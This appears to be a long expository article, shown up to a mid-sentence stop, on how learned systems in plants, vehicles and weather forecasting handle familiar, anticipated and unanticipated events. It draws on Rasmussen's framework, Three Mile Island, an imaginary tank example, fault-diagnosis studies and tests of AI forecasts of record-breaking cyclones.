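# How machine learning systems handle unanticipated events in complex operations

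## Three kinds of event, and for whom they are new

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting its behaviour to data instead of writing rules for it. Power plants, vehicle fleets, hospitals, communication networks and weather services use these learned systems to interpret events, for example to identify the fault behind a set of meter readings or to forecast the path of a storm. Some learned systems also act on their interpretations. Designers build the plant, its procedures, its automation and the learned system in advance, and operators supervise the process or the learned system while it runs.

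Most events in complex operations resemble earlier ones, and a system fitted to records of those earlier events can often handle them. Events that nobody prepared for are harder. Researchers at the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark began working on this problem in the 1960s, before machine learning was used in control rooms. They were concerned with nuclear power plants and their human operators, but the vocabulary they developed also applies to learned systems, with one addition.

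### The classification

*Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992), a paper on what control-room displays should show, orders events along a continuum by their degree of novelty "from the perspective of first operators and then designers". The continuum has three broad areas.

Familiar events are routine, and operators have learned to handle them through experience and training. Unfamiliar but anticipated events are rare, so operators have little experience with them. Designers foresaw these events, however, and built in some means of coping, such as a procedure, a decision support system or an automatic controller. Unfamiliar and unanticipated events are just as rare, but designers did not foresee them, so there is no built-in solution and operators have to improvise.

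The classification first separates the events that operators already know from those they don't, and then divides only the unfamiliar ones by whether designers foresaw them. A disturbance that every designer overlooked, but that then occurred every week, would soon count as familiar, even if the designers had done nothing about it.

### Why designers cannot finish the list

Vicente and Rasmussen reported a consensus that the ideal, a plant in which unanticipated events do not occur, is not technically feasible. They took their main reason from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* (1979). The Commission, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, set up the task force after the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

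The Commission assessed reactor designs against a set of design-basis events, accidents for which an approved analysis must show that the plant meets fixed criteria. The task force acknowledged that each event stood for a class that engineers had judged severe and likely enough to consider, and that the set was never a realistic description of everything that could happen at a plant. Significant sequences might therefore be missing from it. The accident at Three Mile Island had followed a sequence more severe than those in the set.

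Some of the gaps had specific causes. Reactor designers worked to a single failure criterion, which required a safety system to still do its job when one component failed, and the task force found that the criterion left out some passive failures and some operator errors. Analysts had also generally counted ordinary equipment as failed only if it did not start on demand, although heat or humidity after an accident can make a relay switch when it should not. Combinations of faults make these gaps worse, because fifty possible component faults yield 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, too many to write a procedure for each.

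Marron, Pollack and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, take the same position on autonomous systems. Their reasons include inventions that appear after a system is designed, the variety of places and ways in which people use it, and the chance that several overlooked events happen together. They give the example of motorists in Japan in 2011 who met a tsunami on the road, made U-turns and drove away.

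Searching more systematically for possible events improves the list, but it can still leave events out. The task force recommended such searches, using event trees and fault trees, which are diagrams that trace how failures combine and how likely each combination is. A review with reliability methods had already exposed weak auxiliary feedwater systems at some reactors. But a tree contains only the branches that somebody drew. Vicente and Rasmussen describe an experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein in which people estimated failure probabilities from fault trees with whole categories of fault removed. They tended to ignore what was missing. An explicit reminder to consider it helped only in part, and technical experts made the same mistake as novices.

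For the reasons above, some events will be missing from the list. Vicente and Rasmussen went further and called unanticipated events the major cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems, but the evidence for that claim is weaker. The Risø work behind it reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents, and traced the errors that caused them to situations that designers had not anticipated or could not have anticipated. Those reviews date from the 1960s, and reviewers have to judge in hindsight what a designer could have foreseen. Preparing for unanticipated events is still justified, even with considerable doubt about the exact share of accidents they cause.

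The definitions also leave out events that designers foresee but judge too unlikely to provide for. An operator who meets such an event has no more help than if nobody had foreseen it. It seems best to read "anticipated" as "foreseen and provided for", which is how Vicente and Rasmussen themselves describe the class.

### Skill, rule and knowledge

If operators have more help with some kinds of event than with others, they should also think differently depending on the kind of event. Rasmussen's 1983 paper, *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, supplied terms for these differences by distinguishing three levels of human control.

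Skill-based behaviour, such as riding a bicycle, runs without conscious control once a person has formed an intention. In rule-based behaviour, the person combines such routines in a sequence set by a stored rule, which they may have learned from experience, a colleague or a written procedure. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no stored rule applies. The person sets an explicit goal, analyses the situation, and thinks of plans, which they test by trying them or by using their understanding of the system to work out the effects.

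The same instrument can serve at every level. An operator who watches a tank's water gauge and nudges a valve to keep the needle on a line uses the reading as what Rasmussen calls a signal. An operator who knows that a certain procedure starts when the needle falls below a red mark uses it as a sign. An operator who reasons that the missing water must have gone somewhere uses it as a symbol, something that stands for a property of the process.

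The levels roughly match what each kind of event demands, with skill for the familiar, rules for the anticipated and knowledge for the unanticipated. Skills and rules work only where people have learned the cues, so in a novel event people have to reason from their understanding of the process. In practice, people quite often depart from this pattern. Rasmussen said that the levels interact and that the boundary between skill and rule is not distinct. The level also depends on the person's experience, the task and the form in which the information arrives, so a trainee may have to reason through an event that a colleague handles without thinking.

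Experts reason less than the pairing suggests. Vicente and Rasmussen cite studies by Gary Klein and his colleagues of more than a hundred non-routine decisions in firefighting, military operations and engineering design. Even in these incidents, the experts often recognised a plausible course of action and took it without comparing alternatives. This saves time, and in Klein's domains it often worked. But Vicente and Rasmussen caution that the important properties of a high-technology process are usually not visible to the naked eye. Operators depend on displays, and a display can look familiar when the plant is in an unfamiliar state. Rasmussen calls the result a procedural trap, a new situation in which operators apply their normal rules without the usual success.

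The accident at Three Mile Island is the standard example. Operators judged the amount of water in the reactor's cooling system by the level in the pressurizer, a vessel connected to it, which worked while the system was in its usual state. During the accident the coolant reached boiling conditions and steam formed, so the level no longer indicated how much water there was. The operators inferred that there was plenty, although the pressurizer held mainly steam. One of them, Frederick, later told Congress that in accidents the designers had not anticipated, "the indications are insufficient and they may lead you to make wrong inferences". His colleague Faust described the crew going through several procedures to find the one that applied, but no such procedure had been written.

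### A tank, a pump and a fault classifier

A small imaginary plant makes the distinctions easier to follow. It is a simpler version of DURESS, the simulated two-reservoir process that Vicente and Rasmussen used in an experiment on displays.

A pump drives water past an inflow meter and through an inlet pipe into a tank. The water leaves through an outlet valve and past an outflow meter. The tank has a floor area of 10 square metres, and a gauge reports its water level, normally 3 metres, to the control room. In steady operation, 2 cubic metres enter and 2 leave every minute, and a controller on the outlet valve holds the outflow at that rate. If water stops coming in, the level drops by 20 centimetres a minute and the tank is empty after 15 minutes.

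The plant also has a learned fault classifier. Its designer trained it on two years of plant logs in which operators had labelled every fault. Each minute, it uses the last ten minutes of readings from the inflow meter, outflow meter and level gauge to assign a probability to each of the only three labels it can return: normal, pump trip and stuck outlet valve.

A pump trip, in which the pump's protection switches it off, is a familiar event that happens two or three times a month. The inflow reading goes to zero and the level starts to fall. Operators restart the pump, and if it will not start, they close the outlet valve when the gauge shows 1 metre.

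A rupture of the inlet pipe is unfamiliar but anticipated: it has never happened, but the designers wrote a procedure for it. If the pipe ruptured between the inflow meter and the tank, the meter would still show about 2 cubic metres a minute while the water ran onto the floor and the tank level fell. The procedure is to stop the pump, then close the outlet valve before the tank runs low.

Now suppose that a dip in the supply voltage trips the pump and at the same moment freezes the level gauge at its last reading. The inflow shows zero, the outflow shows 2, and the gauge stays at 3 metres. The designers had provided for a pump trip and for a faulty gauge, but had not considered the two together. The usual instruction for a pump that will not restart is to wait until the gauge reaches 1 metre. The frozen gauge never reaches it, so the tank runs dry even though the operators follow the instruction.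 This pair of faults is unfamiliar and unanticipated, but the readings do break a relation that normally holds, since the level in a tank must fall when water flows out and none flows in.

### The learned system as a third party

Whether an event is new to the classifier depends on its training data, not on what the operators have experienced or what the designers foresaw.

A distribution describes which values occur in a dataset and how often. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that it can be expressed as a function that gives the probability of any single observation. The training distribution of the tank's classifier is the range and frequency of situations in its two years of logs: many hours of steady running, several dozen pump trips, a few stuck valves and no ruptures. If X stands for the readings and Y for the true condition of the plant, the training distribution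 is P_train(X, Y), the probability of each combination of readings and condition in the training data.

The usual theory of machine learning assumes that a system will meet the same distribution in use as in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likens this assumption to a contract that deployment often breaks. When that happens, performance on the training distribution P no longer determines performance on the deployment distribution Q, and even perfect behaviour on the situations in the data need not constrain what the system does elsewhere. The same work holds that the problem remains, and becomes more acute, with foundation models, which are large models fitted to very broad collections of data, because the situations in which people use them never match the training mixture exactly.

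Researchers call conditions out-of-distribution when P_train(X, Y) differs from P_deploy(X, Y). *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this label alone does not identify which part of the world has changed. If the tank's pump ages and trips twice as often, the distribution has shifted even though each trip looks just like the old ones. In a narrower use of the term, a single input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the inputs that are likely under the training distribution.

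Even then, the term has more than one meaning. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some researchers reserve it for new classes, while others include changes of style, context or domain within known classes. A pipe rupture would be a new class for the tank's classifier. A pump trip recorded through a noisier replacement gauge would be a known class with altered readings. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document collection used to train and test classifiers, treats new classes and changes within known classes as separate problems, with a test set for each. One set holds 1,002 documents in the known categories from a different source.

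The audit also found that outsiders can easily misjudge what is new to a learned system. Other researchers had tested classifiers on receipts and business cards as out-of-distribution material, but the collection already included receipts in its "budget" category and business cards in "resume". The researchers could not have known this because no one had published definitions of the categories.

Adding the training data as a third viewpoint separates events that the classification alone would group together. Suppose that in dry summers a road tanker tops up the tank every week through a hatch in the roof, so the level rises while the inflow meter shows no more than usual. Operators know the delivery well, but the engineer who prepared the logs mistook those hours for instrument errors and deleted them. The delivery is therefore new to the classifier, even though it happens every week. Designers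 foresaw the pipe rupture, but the logs contain no instance of it. Weather forecasting has the same kind of gap, since meteorologists know that a cyclone can exceed every cyclone on record.

| Event at the tank | Do operators meet it often? | Did designers provide for it? | Is it in the training data? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump trip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Familiar |
| Tanker delivery | Yes | No | No, deleted | Familiar |
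| Pipe rupture | No | Yes | No | Anticipated |
| Pump trip with frozen gauge | No | No | No | Unanticipated |

The column for the training data can change while the rest of the table stays the same. If the designer pooled logs from several hundred similar plants, the logs would probably include some ruptures. The classifier could then learn the pattern, even though the operators at this tank would still never have seen a rupture.

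How a classifier handles an event outside its data depends on its design. The ordinary design makes a closed-set assumption: the labels are fixed in advance, and every input belongs to one of them. *Unsupervised detection and open-set classification of fast-ramped flexibility activation events* (2021) reports that classifiers of events in electricity distribution networks therefore give observations of an unknown class the label of one of the trained classes. The paper also calls it unrealistic to assume that training data describe all existing events, because many kinds occur only rarely and new ones can emerge when the layout of the grid changes. At the tank, the pump trip with the frozen gauge would probably be labelled "pump trip", which is half right but directs operators to the instruction that empties the tank.

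### Words that mean something else

Several common words sit close to "unanticipated" and do not mean the same.

"Rare" describes only how often an event occurs. Unanticipated events are rare by definition, but a pipe rupture is also rare, and the control room has a procedure for it.

An event can also be unexpected for the person on duty but ordinary for the plant. A pump trip at three in the morning startles a tired operator, who then restarts the pump as usual. When people think of unexpected events in everyday life, they seem to think mostly of familiar ones like this. Quinn, Campbell and Keane (2019), in *The Expected Unexpected & Unexpected Unexpected*, asked people to "think of the unexpected" in everyday scenarios. Most answers stayed close to the scenario and named familiar disruptions and common failures of plans. Answers that introduced something new were less common. The participants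 were not engineers working through a hazard analysis, so the finding is little evidence of how well a trained team does. But it suggests that asking a group of people to imagine surprises is a poor way to extend a list of design-basis events.

"Anomalous" describes an observation that departs from a pattern in data, and such a departure may be harmless. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review of systems that interpret three-dimensional data, separates unseen classes from anomalous samples of known ones and gives the example of a vehicle with a large bullbar, which is still a vehicle. At the tank, a holiday week at half the usual flow could give anomalous readings without any fault. A fault that produces normal readings is more worrying. If the inlet pipe ruptured while the gauge was frozen, the instruments would show 2 cubic metres in, 2 out and a steady 3 metres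 while the tank emptied.

The term "unknown unknown" comes closest. Beggs and Tucker (2014), in *Analogue-digital systems with modes of physical behaviour*, quote the version that Donald Rumsfeld made famous in 2002: known unknowns are things we know we don't know, and unknown unknowns are things "we do not know we don't know". The phrase describes what somebody knows, which can change during an event. Designers can also turn part of the unknown into a known unknown beforehand. Beggs and Tucker, who write about software that controls physical equipment, ask for a method of handling situations that none of the software's models fits, and a designer can supply that method without knowing what those situations will be.

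The pump trip with the frozen gauge is an unknown unknown to the tank's designers until the day it happens. An operator who notices that the outflow and the steady level reading cannot both be right knows within a minute or two that something is wrong and that the cause is unknown. The event is then a known unknown to the operator, but it is still unanticipated, because there is no procedure for it and the tank has perhaps twelve minutes of water left.

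## Familiar events and rare events that designers planned for

The tank's classifier should easily recognize a pump trip that happens on its own, because the logs contain several dozen and the next one will probably look similar. The designer can check this in advance by testing the classifier on recorded trips that were left out of its training data. For rare events, designers lack examples for both training and testing unless they find another source.

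### What a test score promises

Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind such tests in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, a paper on faults in bearings, the parts that support a rotating shaft. A loss L(f(x), y) measures how wrong the system's answer f(x) is when the truth is y. The designer wants to know the average loss over all the cases the system will meet, R(f) = E[L(f(X), Y)], where the readings X and conditions Y follow the distribution P(X, Y). Nobody can calculate R, because P is unknown. The average loss on the training examples underestimates R, because training adjusted the system to do well on those examples.

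Designers therefore hold back some examples as a test set. If these are independent draws from P, and nobody has used them to build the system or choose between versions of it, the average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of R. A classifier with 97% test accuracy should then get about 97% of future cases right, if future cases come in the same mix. The score does not show whether the errors are scattered or all fall on one kind of event.

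Designers can easily lose the test set's independence from the training set by accident. Each of the tank's ten-minute windows shares nine minutes with the next, so shuffling the windows before dividing them puts near-copies of the test windows into the training set. Vieira and colleagues describe the same mistake with bearings, where researchers trained and tested on recordings of the same physical part. An earlier review found that 40 of 41 studies using one popular dataset had designs that allowed this error. When other researchers tested on new bearings, accuracy fell from near 100% to around 40–60%.

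Those stricter tests left fewer bearings to train on, which might explain some of the drop in performance. Vieira and colleagues therefore kept the trained model fixed, changed only the test recordings, and still found that performance dropped on unseen bearings. So a learned system can still fail on a familiar kind of fault when the fault occurs in a different physical part. Testers can detect this weakness by holding back whole bearings from the training data or, at the tank, whole pump trips.

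### No failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose a designer tests a system on 3,000 independent cases and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^3000, which equals 5% when p ≈ 0.001. A system with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time, so the designer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. For n trials without failure, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/n.

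An event that makes up 1 in 10,000 cases has a probability of 0.9999^3000, or about 74%, of being missing from all 3,000 trials. A system that failed every time this event occurred would therefore pass most such tests. The bound would still be correct, because the event adds only 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

Enlarging the test is a slow way to learn how a system handles rare events. If an event occurs in one of every 10,000 cases, a designer needs about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and one success is little evidence of reliability. To show with 95% confidence that the system fails in at most 10% of these events, the designer needs 29 of them without a failure, which takes about 290,000 cases on average. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 events without a failure, or about 30 million cases. A plant that yielded ten independent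 cases a day would need roughly 8,000 years to produce that many. Designers therefore have to look for rare events elsewhere or create them.

### Giving rare classes more weight

Rarity also distorts training. Two years contain 1,051,200 minutes. If the tank had 60 ten-minute pump trips in that time, a classifier that returned "normal" every minute would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Vieira and colleagues write accuracy for a yes-or-no fault detector as (1 − p) × TNR + p × TPR, where p is the share of cases with a fault, TNR is the share of normal cases the detector gets right, and TPR is the share of faults it catches. With p below 0.001, accuracy barely depends on whether the detector catches any faults.

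Balanced accuracy, the unweighted average of the scores for each class, shows the problem. The classifier that always returns "normal" gets one of its three classes right, so its balanced accuracy is 33%. Designers can make a similar correction during training by reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each example by a number that is larger for rarer classes. If the logs hold 600 minutes of pump trips and 40 minutes of stuck valves, each stuck-valve minute could count 15 times as much as a pump-trip minute.

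This usually causes some false alarms, and when an event is rare, a false alarm rate of even a few percent can make most alarms false. For example, a detector might catch 99% of an event that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 cases, and raise a false alarm in 1% of the other cases. In a million cases it would give 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, and control room operators would soon ignore it.

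Reweighting also adds no information. Forty minutes of stuck-valve data might come from only four incidents, and counting each one fifteen times does not add a fifth incident. Reweighting cannot help with the pipe rupture at all, because the data contains no examples of one.

Some researchers use a second learned system to generate additional fault samples. *Stacked graph attention network hypertuned by Heteroscedastic and Evolutionary Bayesian Optimization* (Stefenon and Yow, 2026) describes several such projects for nuclear plants, including one that reduced the imbalance in data from a Chinese reactor simulator. But a generator fitted to recorded faults can mostly produce variations of those faults. Designers need a description of the process itself to learn what a rupture looks like before one has happened.

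### Simulated accidents and fault libraries

A process simulator calculates, from the physics of the plant, what the instruments would show during a fault. The designer chooses a fault and a severity, runs the simulation and stores the readings with the correct label. With a collection of these runs, called a fault library, the designer can make an anticipated event as common in the training data as they like.

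Stefenon and Yow used PCTRAN, a program that simulates a generic pressurized water reactor, which is cooled by water kept liquid under high pressure. Its malfunction menu has 20 entries, including a placeholder at number 13 labeled "Reserved for future". The malfunctions include loss-of-coolant accidents in two different pipes, steam line breaks, steam generator tube ruptures, loss of power and fuel-handling accidents. *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data* describes an open dataset made with the same program, which covers 17 accident scenarios plus normal operation, with 96 measurements every ten seconds.

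Simulating even one kind of fault takes many runs. *Grafted Composite Decision Tree* reports 240 runs simulating cooling-water leaks at a power plant's condensers, which turn steam back into water. The researchers added a valve to the simulated pipe and opened it to one of four settings. They also varied the minute the leak began, drew the water source's temperature from a year of real measurements, and lowered the plant's load from 100% to 75% and raised it again during each run. Varying the load is useful because networks trained at a single power level generalize poorly to others, as Stefenon and Yow note in their review of earlier work.

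Scores on libraries of this kind are high. Engineers often report them as F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real faults caught) and has a maximum of 1. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants*, trained and tested a classifier on runs from a simulator of the CPR1000, a Chinese reactor design. They added random noise to make the readings resemble those of real instruments. Stefenon and Yow quote the classifier's F1 as 0.9844.

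Stefenon and Yow's own model averaged above 0.96 on accuracy, precision, recall and F1 over 50 repetitions. Its task was narrower than "fault identification" suggests. They replaced some readings from normal operation with readings from a simulated accident, to imitate a faulty sensor, and trained the model to distinguish these mixtures from normal readings. This is useful because a faulty sensor can otherwise be mistaken for an accident. Most of the analysis used one accident, a large loss of coolant, and they describe the work as preliminary validation.

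In both studies, the training and test data came from the same simulator, so the scores estimate how well the systems would do on further runs of that simulator under the settings the researchers chose. The scores apply to a real plant only as far as the simulator's distribution matches the plant's.

### From the simulator to the plant

Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, compared simulated and real data for anomaly detection, where a system has to flag that something is wrong but not name the fault. They used 30 methods, 26 of them based on deep learning, which fits neural networks with many layers. The simulated data came from the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a benchmark since the 1990s. The real data came from a small distillation plant in Germany and included clogging, overheating, instrument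 malfunctions and operating errors. When a kind of anomaly did not occur on its own, the researchers caused it deliberately.

The average F1 was 0.859 on the simulated plant and 0.532 on the real one, and no method exceeded 0.718 on any of the real datasets. The researchers give three reasons for the gap. The simulated faults started with a sudden step, whereas the real ones developed gradually. Automatic controllers in the real plant partly compensated for faults, which hid them. The real sensors were also 5 to 20 times noisier.

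Hartung and colleagues trained the methods on each dataset separately, and the real faults were harder to detect even with real training data. A model trained only on simulations would also face the mismatch between simulator and plant, so the drop could be larger in practice. The gap of 0.33 is a rough measure, because F1 also depends on how common anomalies are in the test data. The benchmark may also be too easy, since the paper cites a result above 0.93 on it from an untrained network.

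Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, studied imitation cyberattacks instead of faults and reached a similar conclusion. Detection rates on a simulated chemical process did not carry over to a real sodium-cooled test facility, although detectors that ranked high on one tended to rank high on the other.

Real data would be the obvious solution, but companies rarely release it. *NoBOOM*, a collection that includes data from a running process at the chemical company BASF, was a response to this shortage. Hartung and colleagues point out that the worst events, such as severe equipment failures and cascading faults, are difficult or unsafe to reproduce even in a small plant. Designers therefore depend most on simulation for these events, which are also the ones where its accuracy is hardest to check.

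Developers of automated vehicles also simulate wrong-way drivers and children who run out between parked cars, because nobody can stage these events on a public road. How much the vehicle learns from the simulations depends on how realistically the simulated drivers and children move.

### Procedures and declared operating conditions

Designers can write a procedure for an event without having any examples of it. The tank's designers wrote the pipe rupture procedure before any pipe had broken. They could also write a rule, to run alongside the classifier, that displays this procedure whenever both flow meters show about 2 cubic metres a minute and the level has been falling for two minutes, whatever label the classifier returns. This rule would work the first time a pipe ruptured. For an anticipated event with clear symptoms, writing such a rule seems better than waiting for enough data to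 train the classifier.

Designers can also limit the conditions in which they rely on the learned system. They declare the range of conditions in which they have tested it, and its test score applies only within that range. Outside the range, operators switch the system off or another control takes over. In automated driving, the declared range is called the operational design domain, and it may specify road types, speeds and weather. The tank's designer might declare an inflow and an outflow of 0 to 2.5 cubic metres a minute each, a level of 0.5 to 3.5 metres and a water temperature of 5 to 30 °C.

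A list of declared ranges limits each reading separately, so it doesn't exclude impossible combinations. If a pump trips and its gauge freezes, for example, every reading can be within its range even though the readings cannot all be correct. Most of the combinations that such a list permits have never occurred in the plant, so they are not in the test set.

One alternative is to measure how far a situation lies from the training data as a whole. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) does this for a surrogate, a learned system that quickly approximates a slow accident simulation. Over 1,100 test scenarios, the surrogate's errors tended to be larger when the scenario was further from its training distribution. The researchers use this distance to pick out scenarios that need a run of the full simulation. An operator in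 the middle of an accident does not have that fallback. Detectors that raise an alarm at unfamiliar readings also have problems, which a later section discusses.

### A foreseen fault of unforeseen severity

*Grafted Composite Decision Tree* models condenser leaks as valve openings of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, where 1 is fully open. A real leak equivalent to 0.015 falls between two of these, so a classifier trained on the library could probably recognize it. A leak equivalent to 0.3 would be ten times the largest opening. It would still be called a condenser leak, but its readings might resemble another fault or nothing in the training data.

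Designers can test for this by leaving some severities out of training. *From Sensors to Silicon* (2026), which describes fault diagnosis for small networked devices, proposes withholding intermediate or extreme severities to see whether the system has learned more than "a lookup table over intervention amplitudes". I would keep

 these two tests separate, because success between known severities is weak evidence of success beyond them.

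Mild faults can also be hard to detect. Stefenon and Yow simulated their malfunctions at up to 1,000% of normal values, but many faults begin small. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that in simulations of the Tennessee Eastman plant, readings from the early stages of a fault resemble normal ones. A full rupture of the tank lowers the level by 2 metres in ten minutes, while a crack that loses 0.1 cubic metres a minute lowers it by 10 centimetres in the same time. A classifier trained only on full ruptures might well classify the crack as normal.

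The crack is still an anticipated event, because the rupture procedure works for it, with more time to spare. But suppose the pipe tears away from the tank wall near the floor and leaves a hole. Closing the outlet valve no longer keeps the water in, and the procedure has no further step. The designers foresaw a rupture, and the classifier may even label it correctly, but the operators have no prepared response. If "anticipated" means "foreseen and provided for", a rupture is anticipated only when the prepared response still works at that severity, so this one is unanticipated.

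### Two foreseen faults at once

Shin, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Approach to diagnosing multiple abnormal events with single-event training data*, tested whether a neural network trained on single faults could identify two at once. They simulated 15 faults in a nuclear plant, such as a leaking steam generator tube, a break in a charging line and a loss of condenser vacuum, and trained the network on 49 runs of each fault by itself. It was right on every new run of a single fault. They then simulated all 105 possible pairs, each with 49 mixes of severity, and the same network identified both faults in only about 61% of cases. For pairs that included a loss of seal water to a reactor coolant pump, it identified both in 25% of cases.

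The researchers then trained a separate small network to detect each fault, using only the measurements that mattered most for detecting it. Accuracy on the pairs rose to 93.5%, still without a single pair in the training data. It stayed about as high in a further test in which the second fault began 30 seconds after the first.

This is good evidence that a learned system can handle some combinations of faults it has never seen. It can do so because faults of this kind mostly disturb a limited set of measurements, so each remains recognizable when two occur together. Shin and colleagues chose fault severities that would not shut the reactor down within the simulated period. In a more serious accident, safety systems start up and change many measurements together, which may make the separate faults much harder to recognize. All the runs came from a simulator, and training and testing used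 the same range of severities.

Compound faults are easier to diagnose when recordings of them exist. In *Compound Fault Diagnosis for Train Transmission Systems Using Deep Learning*, Rico and Raghavan (2025) reported accuracies of 93.93% on the 42 compound faults in the dataset they used and 97.67% on the 17 single faults.

Even with a correct diagnosis of both faults, operators may not know how to respond. Shin and colleagues warn that the readings during a double fault may not match the symptoms in the written procedures. At the tank, even if a classifier returned both "pump trip" and "frozen gauge", operators would still be waiting for the gauge to reach 1 metre. Someone who had considered the two faults together could easily work out a solution. The level falls 20 centimetres a minute and takes ten minutes to drop from 3 metres to 1, so operators can ignore the gauge and close the valve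 ten minutes after the trip.

### Why a longer list still leaves events out

Once the designers have written that ten-minute rule, the pump trip with the frozen gauge is an anticipated event. Each such addition removes one event from the unanticipated class, and designers who start with the most likely and most dangerous omissions can remove much of the risk.

Still, no list can cover every combination of faults. Shin and colleagues needed 5,145 runs to test the pairs alone. With seven severities for each of their 15 faults, testing the 455 possible triples would take 156,065 runs. Those runs would not vary the order of the faults, the time between them or the reactor's power level, and would include no faults beyond those 15.

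The risks from overlooked events can also add up, even when each is negligible. Suppose designers have overlooked a thousand kinds of event, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per plant per year. A plant then has about a 1% chance per year of experiencing one of them, and a company with 300 such plants should expect about three a year. If the designers find and plan for a hundred of these kinds of event, 90% of that risk remains.

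The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next event will be of a kind missing from a log of past events. It divides the number of kinds that occur exactly once in the log by the total number of events. If a log of 400 disturbances contains 8 kinds that occurred only once, the probability that the next disturbance will be of a new kind is about 2%. The estimate does not show what that kind will be, and it is reliable only if the future resembles the log. A new pump or control program can cause failures that could not have happened in the old plant.

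## Events that people foresaw but the training data lack: record-breaking weather

Governments prepare warnings and evacuation plans for cyclones stronger than any on record, but a learned weather model's training data contain no example of one. The pipe rupture poses the same problem for the tank's classifier.

Some researchers test this gap by deleting storms from the training data and checking how the system forecasts similar storms later. Others wait for the weather to break records and compare the forecasts.

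### Gray swans

Weather researchers call such events gray swans. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trace the term to Lin and Emanuel, who used it for rare events that are physically possible but absent from the historical record. For a learned weather model, Sun and colleagues count an event as a gray swan if it is rarer and stronger than those in the training set. This definition is wider because training data usually start in 1979, so it can include a cyclone from the 1930s that is in the historical record.

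People can work out what a gray swan would look like. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They searched for small changes to the initial conditions that would make it turn west, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012 before it hit the East Coast of the United States. The altered storm followed a track like Sandy's, but its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals (hPa) lower. Average sea-level pressure is about 1,013 hPa, and a lower central pressure means a stronger cyclone.

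A physics-based weather model forecasts from equations for atmospheric motion, which do not change when a storm breaks a record, while a learned model has only the patterns in its training data. FourCastNet, the learned model that Sun and colleagues tested, takes 20 atmospheric variables on a global grid and predicts their values six hours ahead. Feeding each prediction back into the model extends the forecast to several days. FourCastNet is trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with a physics-based model.

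### Removing the strong cyclones

Sun and colleagues made five training sets from the ERA5 data for 1979–2015.

| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data |
| Random | The same amount of data, chosen at random from samples without strong cyclones |
| No strong Pacific cyclones | Samples below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
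| No strong Atlantic cyclones | Samples below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

The 988 hPa limit removes roughly the cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the upper part of the five-step scale for hurricane strength. The researchers trained 25 models, five on each set, from different random starting values. They tested the models on the 20 cyclones of 2018–2023 that they class as Category 5, meaning that pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. These categories are based on ERA5, which shows many cyclones as weaker than they were. The supporting information lists one test cyclone that exists only in ERA5, because of an error in the physics-based model behind it.

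The models trained on the full set and on the random set followed the strengthening of the 20 cyclones fairly well, although they forecast them as somewhat too weak. The models trained without strong cyclones barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa. When a forecast started after the storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, these models weakened the storm back towards the range in their training data.

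In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from models trained on the full and random sets reached Category 5, about a day late. In every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. An emergency manager would have seen a moderate Category 3 storm and no sign of an error in the forecast. Across all 20 cyclones, a few forecasts from these models reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

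Ordinary test scores would not have revealed this weakness. The models trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the tracks of Category 5 cyclones. A cyclone's track depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

The loss of data did not cause the failure, because the random set was just as small. The training data also still included very low pressures, since pressure in the remaining storms outside the tropics often fell below 988 hPa. But those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. The models apparently could not transfer what they had learned from one kind of storm to the other.

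The models did better when the training data included similar storms from another ocean. Models trained without strong Pacific cyclones, but with strong Atlantic ones, forecast that every Category 5 cyclone in the Western Pacific would strengthen, and they often predicted pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, they did about as well as the fully trained models. The reverse test also went fairly well, but it included only four Atlantic storms. The results surprised the researchers because the inputs implicitly encode a storm's location, so a model could have learned to predict strong cyclones in only one ocean.

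### The gradient-wind check

A model might fail on unseen storms because it has not learned the physics that strong and weak storms share. Sun and colleagues therefore checked a relation called gradient-wind balance. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the inward push from the pressure difference in a cyclone approximately balances the outward effects of the circling wind and the Earth's rotation:

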